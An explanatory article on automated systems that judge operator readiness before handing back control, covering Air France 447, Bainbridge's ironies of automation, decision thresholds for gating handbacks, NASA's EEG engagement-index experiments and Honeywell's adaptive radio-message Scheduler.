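# AI systems that judge whether a person is ready before handing back control

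## Why a machine would check whether a person is ready

Many automated systems share a task with a person. The machine does the work while conditions suit it, and the person watches and steps in when conditions don't. Autopilots, chemical plant control systems and some automated cars work this way. The *overseer* is the person responsible for supervising the machine and able, at least in principle, to take control from it. A *handback* is a transfer of control to the overseer that the machine starts, usually because it has met a fault or a situation outside its design.

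In an ordinary handback, the machine returns the task to the person whatever state they are in. Some systems first estimate whether the person can cope, using sensors or the person's behaviour or past performance. A rule, called a *gate*, then allows, delays or refuses the transfer. Gates are meant to help because people who have been watching a machine are often poorly prepared to take over from it. But the estimate can be wrong, and a machine that can keep control has some power over the person whose job is to supervise it.

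### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at night, at about 35,000 feet, with 228 people aboard. The BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, describes what happened in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). At 2:10:05, about eight minutes after the captain had gone to rest and left two copilots in the cockpit, the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust. Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, so the speed readings no longer agreed.

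One copilot said "I have the controls". The aircraft rolled more than eight degrees in two seconds, and he responded by moving the stick from side to side, almost to its limits, and pulling the nose up. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, lost speed, and in less than a minute was outside the conditions in which it could keep flying. It then stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone aboard died.

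The original fault was small and brief. The left-hand display showed the wrong speed for 29 seconds, and the display in front of the copilot who was flying did so for at most 61 seconds. Neither copilot called for the procedure for flying without reliable airspeed, and neither had any in-flight training at high altitude in that procedure or in flying by hand. The computers handed back control because they had detected that the speeds disagreed, but no message on the cockpit display clearly indicated this. One message gave a maximum speed, which could have suggested the opposite danger, flying too fast.

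BEA called the two pilots' surprise a normal reaction for any crew and did not put the accident down to weak pilots. When it studied earlier losses of airspeed in cruise, it found that crews tended not to apply the emergency manoeuvre, and that almost all those who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant. In May 2026 a Paris appeals court convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter and held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). The ruling reversed a 2023 acquittal, and both companies announced appeals to France's highest court, as Newswav's *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* reports.

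### What watching does to people

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the general problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), 26 years before the accident. She was writing mainly about process plants, with some examples from flight decks. She starts with a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable and tries to replace them with automation. The designer cannot automate everything, so the operators keep the tasks that were too hard to automate and also have to monitor the rest. She argues that the automation itself makes people unfit for this remaining work.

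Physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the fine sense of how far to move a control and when. An experienced operator changes a plant's output smoothly with few adjustments, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. After watching a machine run the plant for long enough, the experienced operator may control it like a beginner again. If the plant then responds oddly, the operator will find it hard to tell whether the plant is faulty or the last adjustment was clumsy. People also take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

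Knowledge of the plant declines in a similar way, since people recall best what they use often. Operators also need to know what the plant is doing right now. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. In that time they form predictions and partly made decisions, which they could not get from a glance at the dials. An operator who has to act quickly after a handback does not have time to do this.

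An operator assigned to watch an automated system may still not be ready to take over. Experiments on vigilance, going back to the work of the psychologist Norman Mackworth around 1950, indicate that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automation can also make a growing fault hard to detect by compensating for it, which keeps the readings normal until the fault is beyond control.

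Flight 447 fits this account only in part. The swings in roll resemble those of Bainbridge's beginner, but BEA attributed them to surprise and to an unusual control mode that the aircraft had just entered. The copilots' skill at hand-flying in thin air also could not have faded from disuse if nobody had trained it in the first place. Bainbridge had a similar worry about the automated plants of her day, because former manual operators were monitoring them and later generations could not be expected to have the same skills. This led to what she called perhaps the final irony, that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

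Researchers now call these effects the *out-of-the-loop problem*. The loop is the control loop, in which someone acts on a system, observes the result and acts again. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving*, trace the phrase to a 1972 patent on automated aircraft control. They also cite experiments from the 1970s and 1980s in which pilots outside the loop were slower to notice changes in how a system responded, and recovered less well, than pilots who had kept manual control. They wrote that it was common to think automation harms a driver's ability to step in, but that there was still no concrete evidence for this. One difficulty was that some researchers used the phrase to mean that the driver had no hands on the wheel, while others meant that the driver had stopped paying attention, and either can happen without the other. Their own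 definitions therefore use both physical control and monitoring, with an intermediate state, "on the loop", for a driver who monitors the road while the car steers.

People who are paying attention are also prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestions over other evidence, even when that evidence is correct. It leads people to follow wrong instructions and to miss problems because no alarm has sounded. In one cockpit study, every pilot who received a false alert to shut down an engine shut it down, though in interviews they insisted that they would only have reduced its power to idle.

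An automated display may have misled the copilot of Flight 447. The flight director, a pair of bars on the pilot's display that show where to point the aircraft, had disappeared when the airspeed readings failed. It came back four seconds before the long stall warning began, and its bars indicated a slightly higher nose. BEA thought it likely that the copilot followed the bars and that they made the warning harder to believe. A readiness check would add another automated suggestion, and a pilot whom the machine has just cleared may well take that as evidence of being fit to fly.

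### What readiness is

*Readiness* is the person's capacity to do the task adequately within the time available. A driver who has been reading may not be ready to steer in two seconds but may be ready in thirty. Merat and colleagues divide driving into nested levels with different timescales: steering and braking take milliseconds to seconds, manoeuvres such as lane changes take seconds to minutes, and route-finding takes minutes to hours. At a given moment, a driver might be ready to choose an exit but not to hold the lane.

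Presence, wakefulness, attention and willingness are easier to measure than readiness and can be mistaken for it. Presence is the easiest, since a switch in the seat can detect it. The copilots of flight 447 were present, awake and attending to the flight. About two minutes before the autopilot disconnected, they had adjusted the weather radar and turned 12 degrees left, probably to avoid a storm. When it disconnected, one of them was willing to fly and said so at once, in what BEA described as a learned reflex. A check for any of these qualities would probably have cleared both copilots. A subtler check might have detected some strain, because the turbulence and a plan to climb were already taking up part of their attention. But a sensor monitoring the two men probably could not have detected a gap in their training.

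Even where attention is the right thing to measure, measurements of it call for some caution. In 1981 the engineer William Rouse suggested that a computer could monitor operators' eye movements to check that they were scanning their instruments properly, and Bainbridge repeated the suggestion as a way to prevent tunnel vision. This was an early proposal for a *readiness estimate*, the machine's inference about the person's readiness. But the operators who logged numbers without noticing them must have been looking at the dials, so eye movements don't show whether a person has understood what they see.

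According to Bainbridge, skilled operators know they can take over if they have to. Inferring skill from confidence is much less reliable. The pilots in the engine study were wrong about what they themselves would do, and an operator whose skill has faded over years of monitoring may have had no occasion to find out. Asking people whether they are ready therefore provides some information, but it can mislead in the very cases a readiness check is meant to catch.

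### Handbacks and human takeovers

In the cases so far, the machine starts the transfer. A person can also start one by grabbing the wheel, switching a plant to manual or pressing the stop button, which is called a *human takeover*. A gate can apply to either kind of transfer, but the consequences for the person differ greatly.

A readiness check can delay a handback that the machine initiated, or it can block a takeover that the person initiated. Only blocking a takeover limits the person's authority over the machine, because in a delayed handback the person has not asked for control. If the person reaches for the controls during a delay, the system must either yield or refuse the takeover. Which of these it does is probably the most important design choice in any such system.

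One reason to check whether a person is ready before handing over control is that people sometimes take it by mistake, while drunk, or in a panic. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where the operators switched the process to manual on the night shift unless management was present. Management would probably have wanted a lock to prevent this.

The objections are stronger, though. People often take over because they think the machine is wrong, and if they are right, the readiness estimate comes from a machine that is already making mistakes. People may also try to take control when they are busiest. Bainbridge quotes an observation by the researcher H. W. Sinaiko that men left most of an assignment task to a computer when loads were light, but overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. A system that treated a heavy load as a sign of unreadiness would refuse most often at those times.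 Refusing control could also deprive people of practice. One of Bainbridge's remedies for fading skill was a short period of hands-on control in each shift, which the night operators were in effect giving themselves. A system that refused control to people whose skills had faded would deny them this practice and weaken their skills further.

### The simplest gate

Before handing back control, a machine may estimate the probability, *p*, that the person is ready. It can then make two kinds of mistake. A *false release* gives control to a person who is not ready, with a loss of *U*. A *false refusal* withholds control from a person who is ready, with a loss of *W*. Correct decisions count as zero loss.

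If the machine hands back, it makes a mistake only when the person is unready, which has probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*U*. If it keeps control, it makes a mistake only when the person is ready, and the expected cost is *pW*. Handing back is the better choice, or at least no worse, when (1 − *p*)*U* ≤ *pW*. Rearranging gives the rule:

hand back when *p* ≥ *U* / (*U* + *W*)

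If a false release is nine times as bad as a false refusal (*U* = 9 and *W* = 1), the threshold is 9/10, so the machine should hand back control only if it estimates at least a 90% probability that the person is ready. Only the ratio of *U* to *W* matters, so values of 900 and 100 would give the same threshold.

The size of *W* depends mostly on what the machine can do instead. Bainbridge advised that a system should shut down automatically where doing so is simple and cheap. In those cases *W* is small and the gate can be strict. An aircraft in the air cannot shut down, because someone or something has to keep it stable. If the machine is failing, every further second under its control is dangerous, and *W* may rise from 1 to 9. The threshold then falls to 9/18, or 0.5, and the machine should hand over to a person who is as likely as not to be ready.

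The gate therefore also needs an estimate of the machine's own reliability. Suppose the machine assigns probability *f* to the possibility that it is failing, and *W* is 1 if it is sound and 9 if it is failing. The expected value of *W* is then 1 + 8*f*, and the threshold for confidence in the person is 9/(10 + 8*f*). At *f* = 0.25, the threshold is 0.75. A machine that is failing but sets *f* near zero will still require about 90% confidence in the person, even though the person's help is worth most then.

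The threshold should fall even further than the calculation shows. The calculation leaves out any harm from keeping control from an unready person, which is reasonable while the machine works but wrong when it doesn't. *U* should be the *extra* harm from releasing control to an unready person compared with keeping it, and that difference shrinks as the machine gets worse. If *U* drops to 3 while *W* is 9, the threshold is only 0.25.

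A readiness check alone would have done little for flight 447. The autopilot disconnected because it had lost the speed data it relied on. Refusing to hand back control would have helped only if the aircraft had some other way to stay stable in the meantime, perhaps by holding a fixed pitch and thrust until the readings returned. Bainbridge argued that where a failure develops within seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable, and that if this is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process.

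### How often the check is wrong

A real sensor gives the machine a reading, and what the reading implies about *p* depends on how common unready people are to begin with. Take 1,000 handbacks in which 95% of the people are ready. The sensor catches 90% of the unready and wrongly flags 5% of the ready, which sounds like a good sensor. The average results are these:

| | Ready | Unready | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
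| Sensor clears the person | 902.5 | 5 | 907.5 |
| Sensor flags the person | 47.5 | 45 | 92.5 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

If the machine refuses everyone the sensor flags, it stops 45 unready people and misses 5. It also refuses 47 or 48 ready people, so about half of its refusals are mistakes. Ready people so outnumber unready people that a small error rate among them produces as many flags as a high detection rate among the unready. With the same sensor, about 85% of refusals would fall on ready people if only 1% of people were unready, and about 18% if 20% were. A sensor's accuracy in a laboratory, where the experimenters may have made half the volunteers drowsy on purpose, is therefore a poor guide to how often its refusals on the road will be mistaken. If the sensor reads certain faces or eyes badly, most of the false refusals will fall on the same few people.

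The gate is useful even though half its refusals are wrong. With *U* = 9 and *W* = 1, a machine without a sensor would always hand back control, because the 95% chance that a person is ready exceeds the 90% threshold. Its 50 false releases would produce a total loss of 450. The gate reduces the loss to 92.5, with 45 from the remaining false releases and 47.5 from false refusals. A flagged person has about a 51% chance of being ready, well below the threshold, so refusing is correct.

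If the machine is failing and *W* is 9, the threshold is 50%. A flagged person has a 51% chance of being ready, so the machine should hand back even to the people the sensor flags. The expected loss per thousand handbacks would be 472.5 if the machine obeyed the sensor and 450 if it ignored it. Using the sensor is therefore slightly worse than having no sensor, although its accuracy hasn't changed.

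## NASA's experiments with automation switched by brain waves

In the 1990s, researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center in Virginia built a system that estimated from brain activity how engaged a person was in a task. When engagement fell, the system made the person do the task by hand, whereas the gates described so far keep control away from a person who seems unready.

The researchers were worried about pilots who spend long periods watching automation. In incident reports, pilots had described daydreaming, "spacing out" from boredom and fixing their attention on one thing. Pope, Bogart and Bartolome (1995), in *Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task*, presented a way to test whether an automated flight deck design suits its operators. A computer uses the operator's brain signals to adjust how much of the work is automated, and the designer looks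 for the mix that keeps engagement steady. They called this a *biocybernetic loop*, in which each change to the task alters the brain signals, which then determine the next change.

### From brain waves to a joystick

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records small voltages from electrodes on the scalp. The original experiment had only six participants. Freeman (1995), in *Functional Relationships Among Monitoring Performance*, repeated it with 36 students and described the procedure in detail. On each student's screen, a circle kept drifting away from a cross in the centre. In manual mode the student steered it back with a joystick, and in automatic mode the computer steered while the student watched. This tracking task belongs to the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a set of computer tasks that resemble a flight crew's work. The battery also includes monitoring gauges, communication and managing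 fuel.

Four electrodes picked up signals from the top and upper back of the head. The computer separated the signal by frequency and measured the power, or strength, of three bands. Beta waves (13 to 22 cycles a second) tend to strengthen as people become more aroused. Alpha waves (8 to 13) and theta waves (4 to 8) tend to strengthen as engagement drops. The *engagement index* combines them:

engagement index = beta power / (alpha power + theta power)

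The computer averaged the index over 40 seconds and updated it every two seconds. It gave the student the joystick if the index was falling and took over the tracking if the index was rising.

As an invented example, suppose a student watching the circle has an alpha power of 6, theta of 4 and beta of 3. The index is 3/(6 + 4), or 0.30. The student's mind wanders, alpha rises to 7 and theta to 5, and the index drops to 3/12, or 0.25. This drop makes the computer switch to manual mode. Steering takes effort, so alpha drops to 5 and theta to 3 while beta rises to 4. The index rises to 4/8, or 0.50, and the computer resumes steering. Later experimenters multiplied the index by 20, which would turn these values into 6, 5 and 10.

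### Running the rule in reverse

Pope and colleagues judged each candidate formula for an engagement index by how the whole loop behaved when it used that formula, because there is no direct measure of engagement to check an index against.

The rule in the example produces *negative feedback*, as a thermostat does. When the index falls, the system switches to manual control, which should raise the index. When the index rises, the system switches to automatic mode, which should lower it. If the index responds to the task, it will stay near a middle value while the task alternates between manual and automatic in short, regular cycles. Engineers call this pattern stable operation.

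Reversing the rule produces *positive feedback*. A falling index leads to automatic mode, where the person has less to do, so the index should fall further and the person should stay in that mode. A rising index leads to manual control and should keep rising. The periods between switches become longer and less regular.

A good index produces a clear contrast between the two feedback rules, since one unrelated to the task would behave much the same under both. Pope and colleagues compared seven formulas, including three experimental controls, and beta/(alpha + theta) performed best. Freeman tested three formulas, each on twelve students. Only beta/(alpha + theta) consistently produced more switches under negative feedback, and the effect lasted through all three 16-minute trials.

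This is good evidence that the index changes when a person goes from watching to steering, but weaker evidence that it measures attention, because steering also involves moving a hand. A signal that registered only the hand movement could presumably pass the same test. Freeman later acknowledged in *Biocybernetic Control of Vigilance Task Parameters* (2000) that it was unclear how this continuous movement affected the system.

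Another weakness of the original rule was that it used only the direction of change. If a person's index is normally 8 and rises from 4 to 5, the computer takes over the task even though the person is still far less engaged than usual. Later versions therefore measured each person's average index beforehand and switched to manual when the index was below that baseline and to automatic when it was above.

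### Whether people performed better

Freeman had usable tracking scores for only the last 18 of his students. Their average error was 11.07 under negative feedback and 12.03 under positive feedback, a difference of about 8%. Prinzel tested the loop the same year for his master's thesis at Old Dominion University, where Freeman also worked. In *A Bio-Cybernetic System for Regulating Operator Engagement*, Prinzel (1995) used it with people doing either one or three tasks from the battery. He concluded that the loop could moderate their engagement and was sensitive to increases in *workload*, meaning how much of a person's limited mental capacity a task uses. In *A Closed-Loop System for Examining Psychophysiological Measures for Adaptive Task Allocation*, Prinzel, Freeman and colleagues (2000) also compared one task with three. They reported that the loop significantly affected performance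 and how hard people felt they were working as the load increased.

However, comparing negative with positive feedback makes the loop look better than it is, because positive feedback is designed to push engagement to extremes. Frequent switching may also help regardless of what triggers it. In one earlier experiment, six pilots tracked best when the task switched between pilot and automation on a fixed 15-second cycle, rather than every 30 or 60 seconds.

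*Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation* (Prinzel, Pope and colleagues, 2001) separated these effects by using *yoked* controls. Twelve students worked with the loop. Another twelve each received the same sequence of switches as a partner in the first group, but their own brain activity had no effect. A third group of twelve got a similar number of switches at random times. Average tracking error was 8.55 with the loop, 11.06 for the yoked students and 10.45 for the random group. These averages cover both kinds of feedback, but the loop's advantage came from the negative-feedback trials. In those trials, the students using the loop also counted about 94 of the 96 high-pitched tones played during the task, against 87 for their yoked partners. This is the strongest evidence that it matters whether the switching responds to the person's own brain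 activity.

Other experiments with yoked controls have supported the loop less clearly. In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues analysed results from 36 people who had to track, manage fuel and monitor gauges at the same time. The loop made no significant difference to any of the three tasks, and average tracking error was slightly higher with it (29.8 against 28.1). But among people whose questionnaire answers suggested that they were complacent about automation, those with the loop recalled instrument readings about as well as everyone else, while those in the yoked group did worse. This is one favourable result among several measures, so it would need repeating.

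Freeman's later experiments were closer to the work that had first worried NASA. People watched pairs of lines flash on a screen for 40 minutes and responded when a pair was slightly taller than usual. If the index fell, the lines came at 60 a minute instead of 20, and if it rose, they slowed to six. The negative-feedback group detected more targets as the session went on, while the positive-feedback group fell to detecting fewer than half. But the yoked partners of the negative-feedback group did about as well as the people whose brains had set the pace, so the benefit may have come from the schedule of fast and slow periods. In a second experiment with 40 people, the computer changed the size of the targets, and the type of feedback had no significant effect on how many they detected. A tone after each missed target did help them detect the medium and large ones.

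Bailey and colleagues also compared the brain-driven loop, in which the machine decides when tasks move between itself and the person (*adaptive automation*), with a version in which the person decides (*adaptable automation*). In the adaptable version, pressing a key automated the tracking for ten seconds. Performance did not differ significantly between the two, but people rated their workload 20% lower with the brain-driven version. Bailey and colleagues argued that deciding when to ask for help is an extra task. That seems plausible, although the comparison joined two separate experiments, and anyone who wanted more than ten seconds of help had to keep pressing the key. Most people hardly used the key, and left the tracking automated for only about 7% of the time.

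The group developing the loop reported the most awkward finding about it, that switching can make performance worse. Prinzel, Pope and Freeman (2001), in *Application of Physiological Self-Regulation and Adaptive Task Allocation Techniques*, describe an earlier experiment in which Prinzel and three other colleagues divided engagement into six levels. Switching improved performance overall, but tracking became significantly worse just after a switch. The experimenters found this harm only after switches in the middle range of engagement. They concluded that adaptive automation helps when workload is very low or very high and makes performance worse in between. If so, the loop should not switch while a person is doing reasonably well, and reacting to every small change in engagement will interrupt people needlessly.

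### Handing over control to restore attention

In the yoked experiment, Prinzel and colleagues described negative feedback as a way to bring people to the best level of engagement. It relieved people of the task when their engagement was above their baseline, much as some military systems take work away from an overloaded operator. It gave them the task when their engagement was below their baseline, which is the opposite of withholding control from an inattentive driver.

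A gate judges whether the person is ready at the moment of decision, so giving control to an unready person is a mistake. In the NASA loop, the transfer itself is supposed to make the person more ready, so some clumsy steering at the start may be worth accepting because the person will be paying attention a minute later.

Whether that trade is sensible depends on what can go wrong in the first minute. In the laboratory, a circle drifted a little further from a cross, and the working automation could take the task back at any time. The crew of flight 447 had no such fallback after the autopilot disconnected, so giving them the controls to make them more alert would have made no sense. The loop is better suited to the uneventful hours before a failure, when it would work rather like the short daily periods of manual control that Bainbridge recommended.

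Little in this research shows whether such periods prepare people for a real failure. Bailey and colleagues came closest to testing this, because their participants had to spot gauges that the automation had failed to correct. People with the loop caught 87% of these failures and the yoked group caught 77%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The best way to re-engage someone seems to depend on the task. In Freeman's first watch experiment, the negative-feedback rule sped up the display for people whose index had dropped. In his second, it made the targets larger and easier to see.

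### Learning to control the index

People using the loop had no button to request or refuse the joystick, so they could influence the switching only by changing their own brain activity. Prinzel, Pope and Freeman set out to teach people to do this. They assigned 18 students to three groups of six.

The system again used six levels of engagement. If the index fell more than one standard deviation (a measure of its normal variation) below the student's baseline, the student did a difficult version of the tracking task by hand. If it rose more than one standard deviation above the baseline, the computer took over the tracking. Between these limits, the student did an easier version by hand.

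The first group saw their engagement level on the screen during training and tried to keep it near the middle. They then practised guessing the level, and all reached 70% accuracy. They also saw accurate scores for their tracking. The second group had the same training but with false engagement levels and tracking scores, and the third group practised without either. A week later everyone tracked for 30 minutes with no feedback.

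| Average result | Trained | False feedback | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking error | 2.03 | 7.77 | 6.62 |
| Tracking error in the 30 seconds after a switch | 9.87 | 16.89 | 15.43 |
| Workload rating | 38.0 | 58.7 | 66.7 |
| Number of switches | 19.0 | 40.5 | 40.3 |

These differences are very large, but with only six people in each group they are weak evidence for basing a training programme on. The trained students differed from the others both in having learned to recognise their engagement level and in having practised tracking with accurate scores, and that practice alone might have improved their steering. The experimenters included one automation failure, 22 minutes into the final session, in the tasks that the students were not doing by hand, but they reported no results for it.

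In interviews afterwards, students in the other two groups said they did not know why the task kept changing and had not felt disengaged when the difficult version appeared. An overseer in that position cannot tell whether the machine has detected a real lapse or made a mistake.

Training gives the overseer back some influence, but it also weakens the measurement. Prinzel, Pope and Freeman pointed out that the loop rewards a person for producing the brain pattern that makes the computer do more of the work. They suggested that someone might learn, with practice, to set the division of labour as they preferred. In a tracking task, this is a reasonable, if roundabout, way to override the automation. But if the same index decided whether a person was fit to take control, someone with this skill could pass the check without being fit.

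### What the index misses

A higher index does not reliably mean better performance. The trained students had the lowest index of the three groups in the final session, and they tracked best. In Freeman's watch experiment, people who saw lines at a constant 60 a minute had a higher index than those who saw six a minute, but they detected a smaller share of the targets. He suggested that the fast rate made people more aroused and less able to attend.

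Over-engagement is a more dangerous version of this problem. *Biocybernetic Adaptation Strategies*, by Stephens, Dehais and other NASA and French aerospace researchers, defines it as giving one source of information or one goal too much attention for too long. The paper cites an in-flight study in which the engagement index was sensitive to such episodes, when pilots failed to hear an alarm. *Neuroergonomic Attention Assessment in Safety-Critical Tasks* reports that when flying became more difficult, the index rose and pilots missed more of the test sounds, so a check that treated a high index as a sign of readiness would have judged them ready.

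Researchers have also questioned what the formula measures. It treats theta waves as a sign of low engagement, but early studies found that theta activity near the front of the head increases as a task gets harder. Another common measure of workload therefore divides frontal theta by alpha, so more theta raises the score. The two measures use different electrodes and don't necessarily contradict each other, but *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* describes the relationship between them as unclear, and some of the data come from only four people.

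A more basic criticism applies to any ratio of EEG frequency bands. An EEG contains rhythms, which show up as peaks at particular frequencies, and irregular background activity, which is stronger at low frequencies and adds power to every band. Donoghue, Dominguez and Voytek (2020), in *Electrophysiological Frequency Band Ratio Measures Conflate Periodic and Aperiodic Neural Activity*, argue that band ratios mix the two. If the background becomes flatter across frequencies, beta power rises relative to alpha and theta, and the engagement index goes up even though no rhythm has changed. The background varies with age, with sleep and wakefulness, and during mental tasks, according to *A Systematic Review of Aperiodic Neural Activity in Clinical Investigations*. The index may still help in judging readiness, since wakefulness affects it. But a given value is harder to interpret, and comparing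 values between people is risky. The later NASA experiments partly avoided this second problem by giving each person their own baseline.

Engagement indexes still do well on easy tests. *Assessment of the Psycho-Emotional State Induced by Open-Skill Sport Activity* compared 37 of them, and most could distinguish resting from playing table tennis. Telling a ready driver from a nearly ready one requires a much finer judgement, and the existence of 37 indexes suggests that researchers have not agreed on how to make it.

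Stephens and colleagues nevertheless propose that a partly automated vehicle could track its operator's mental state and use it to judge whether that person could take back control. The engagement index would be a poor choice for this on its own, because it doesn't show what the person is engaged in. A driver absorbed in writing a text message might well produce a high reading.

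## Military systems that sensed overload and stepped in

In the early 2000s, the US Army was worried about soldiers with too much to do, whereas NASA's researchers worried mostly about pilots with too little. The Army's Future Force Warrior programme planned to put every soldier on a data network, and someone in a firefight might then receive far more messages than they could follow. Radio already worked badly in the first minutes of an intense mission, when everyone is concentrating on something else. On one well-known raid, a commander missed the messages telling him that the plan had changed, and found out only when another commander grabbed him. When he then radioed his own troops, they didn't respond either.

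The engineering company Honeywell built the Communications Scheduler to deal with this problem. The project was partly funded by Augmented Cognition, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA that supported systems that estimate a person's mental state from body and brain signals and adapt the work to it. The Scheduler controlled which radio messages the soldier heard and when, but left the soldier in charge of the weapon and the platoon.

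### How the Scheduler worked

*Closing the Loop of an Adaptive System with Cognitive State* (Dorneich, Whitlow and colleagues, 2004) describes a version with five "gauges". Three estimated the soldier's state before a message arrived, and two estimated afterwards whether the message had got through.

| Gauge | Signal | When the Scheduler used it |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | NASA's EEG index | Before the message |
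| Arousal | Variation in the time between heartbeats | Before the message |
| Stress | Pupils, heart, skin conductance and a shoulder muscle | Before the message |
| Executive load | EEG from the front and middle of the scalp | After the message |
| Novelty | The brain's response to the tone announcing the message | After the message |

The novelty gauge measured the P300, a change in voltage when the brain registers a rare sound that matters to the task. The P300 shrinks when someone is absorbed in something else, so a weak one suggested that the soldier had no attention left for the message.

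The Scheduler could play a message with a normal tone, play it with a more noticeable tone, show it as text or hold it until the mission was over, depending on the message's priority and the first three gauges. If the other two gauges suggested that the soldier had missed a spoken message, the Scheduler played it again.

Twelve men with some experience playing shooting games tested the system in a video-game city. Each led a platoon to an objective, shot at enemies but not at his own side, and answered the radio, with the Scheduler on in some runs and off in others. When the workload was high, the men understood more of the messages and hit more enemies with the Scheduler on. They took longer to reach the objective, partly because they sometimes stopped to wait for a message after hearing its tone. The share of messages they answered correctly did not rise significantly.

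The men acknowledged 72.5% of messages the first time. The Scheduler repeated 71.6% of the messages they had missed and 23.7% of those they had acknowledged. For every 100 messages, that is about 20 repeats of missed messages and 17 of acknowledged ones. Dorneich and colleagues point out that some men may have acknowledged messages automatically, without taking them in, so some of the 17 may have been useful. An unnecessary repeat also does little harm, whereas the same error rate would be much harder to accept in a system that refused people control.

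A radio with no sensors could have done better on this measure by repeating every message the soldier failed to acknowledge. It would have caught all the missed messages and repeated none of the others. The gauges could help only with automatic replies and with the roughly 30% of messages that needed no reply.

Dorneich, Mathan and colleagues (2005), in *Enabling Improved Performance though a Closed-Loop Adaptive System*, simplified the rules. Workload now counted as high if any of the engagement, arousal and stress gauges was high, because different people showed strain on different gauges. The Scheduler treated a message as understood only if both of the remaining gauges indicated that the soldier had understood it. Both rules favour intervening. If each of the three workload gauges wrongly read high 10% of the time, independently of the others, at least one would do so about 27% of the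 time (1 − 0.9³).

Fourteen men tested this version, along with some other aids that the same gauges switched on:

| Aid | Measure | Without aid | With aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communications Scheduler | Messages obeyed or answered correctly | 57 of 143 | 114 of 143 |
| Communications Scheduler | Questions about the mission answered correctly | 22 of 84 | 49 of 84 |
| Vibrating belt that gave directions | Ambushes entered | 19 | 5 |
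| Partly completed form for evacuating casualties | Questions about the evacuation answered correctly | 50 of 98 | 98 of 98 |
| Boxes drawn around likely targets in photographs | Accuracy in identifying targets | 66.2% | 85% |

These are large gains. Runs with the Scheduler took about twice as long, as the experimenters had expected, because more of the men heard the orders to stop and hold their position.

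### What the soldiers stopped knowing

*Considering Etiquette in the Design of an Adaptive System* (Dorneich, Ververs and colleagues, 2012) describes a later test of the Scheduler, held outdoors. Eight men without military experience walked around a field while acting as platoon leaders. Each wore an EEG cap and a heart sensor and carried a computer in a backpack. Beforehand, the computer recorded each man's signals during light and heavy work, and these recordings were used to train a *classifier*, a program that sorts new readings into categories, to tell the two apart. Its accuracy ranged from 70% to 95% while people were moving.

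When the classifier detected high workload, the Scheduler automatically sent low-priority radio messages to a handheld computer as text. High-priority messages still came over the radio, after a louder tone. The Scheduler kept diverting messages until the man's workload had fallen, he had read all the diverted messages, and he had pressed a button to confirm this. The designers had found that switching back and forth with every change in workload could be confusing, since a spoken message might make no sense to someone who hadn't read the ones before it.

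At the higher of two message rates, almost nine a minute, the men kept more accurate counts of people sighted and gave their squads more accurate orders when the Scheduler was available. But they knew less about the wider mission. On three questions asked afterwards about the low-priority messages, which covered things like their location and the status of other teams, they got 30% right without the Scheduler and none right with it. Usable data came from only five men, so the exact figures mean little, though the difference was statistically significant. Mission awareness had improved with the Scheduler in the 2005 test, but those questions concerned critical information, which the Scheduler was designed to convey.

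The diverted messages stayed on the handheld computer, and the men chose not to read them while they were busy. They kept their authority, but an overseer decides when to step in based partly on what they know, so a machine that filters information can influence that decision without taking control. In this scenario, the designer had set each message's priority in advance. Dorneich and colleagues note that a real commander has to follow messages about other friendly units to avoid firing on them, so a message that looks unimportant to the sender may matter a great deal a few minutes later.

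### Whether the estimate helped, or only the aid

Honeywell compared each aid with no aid, which doesn't show that the brain and heart signals were useful. A partly completed form will reduce a soldier's mistakes whether it appears because of his heart rate or at random.

In the photograph task, the boxes were supposed to appear when a person's engagement dropped, and the experimenters made targets rare for 20 minutes to cause this. But accuracy among people without the aid was 65.8% at the start and 66.2% at the end, so there was no decline in performance for the gauge to detect. The boxes still raised accuracy to 85%. This shows the value of combining a person with target-finding software, which scored 68% by itself, but gives little evidence about whether the timing of the boxes helped.

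An invented example separates the two effects. Suppose a person is overloaded 20% of the time. A sensor switches the aid on during 80% of the overloaded moments and, by mistake, during 20% of the others, so the aid is on for 32% of the time overall. The aid is worth 10 points in an overloaded moment. In other moments it might still be slightly useful, worth 5 points, or it might get in the way and cost 2. The average benefits are:

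| When the aid is on | Aid useful at other times (+5) | Aid harmful at other times (−2) |
|---|---|---|
| When the sensor detects overload | 2.40 | 1.28 |
| At random, for the same total time | 1.92 | 0.13 |
| Always | 6.00 | 0.40 |

In the first column, a comparison with no aid would credit the system with 2.40 points, but random timing would have earned 1.92 of them. Leaving the aid on permanently would have been better still. In the second column, almost all of the benefit comes from the sensor. In general, the advantage over random timing is

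*h*(1 − *h*)(*t* − *f*)(*b*₁ − *b*₀)

where *h* is the share of time the person is overloaded, *t* and *f* are the sensor's rates of correct and false detection, and *b*₁ and *b*₀ are the aid's value during overload and at other times. If the aid is equally useful at all times, even a perfect sensor adds nothing. An experiment therefore needs a random or yoked schedule to test the timing, and an aid that is always on to test whether it needs a trigger at all. Many later experiments still lacked these comparisons. *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, a 2016 study of simulated air traffic control, compared aiding switched on with aiding switched off.

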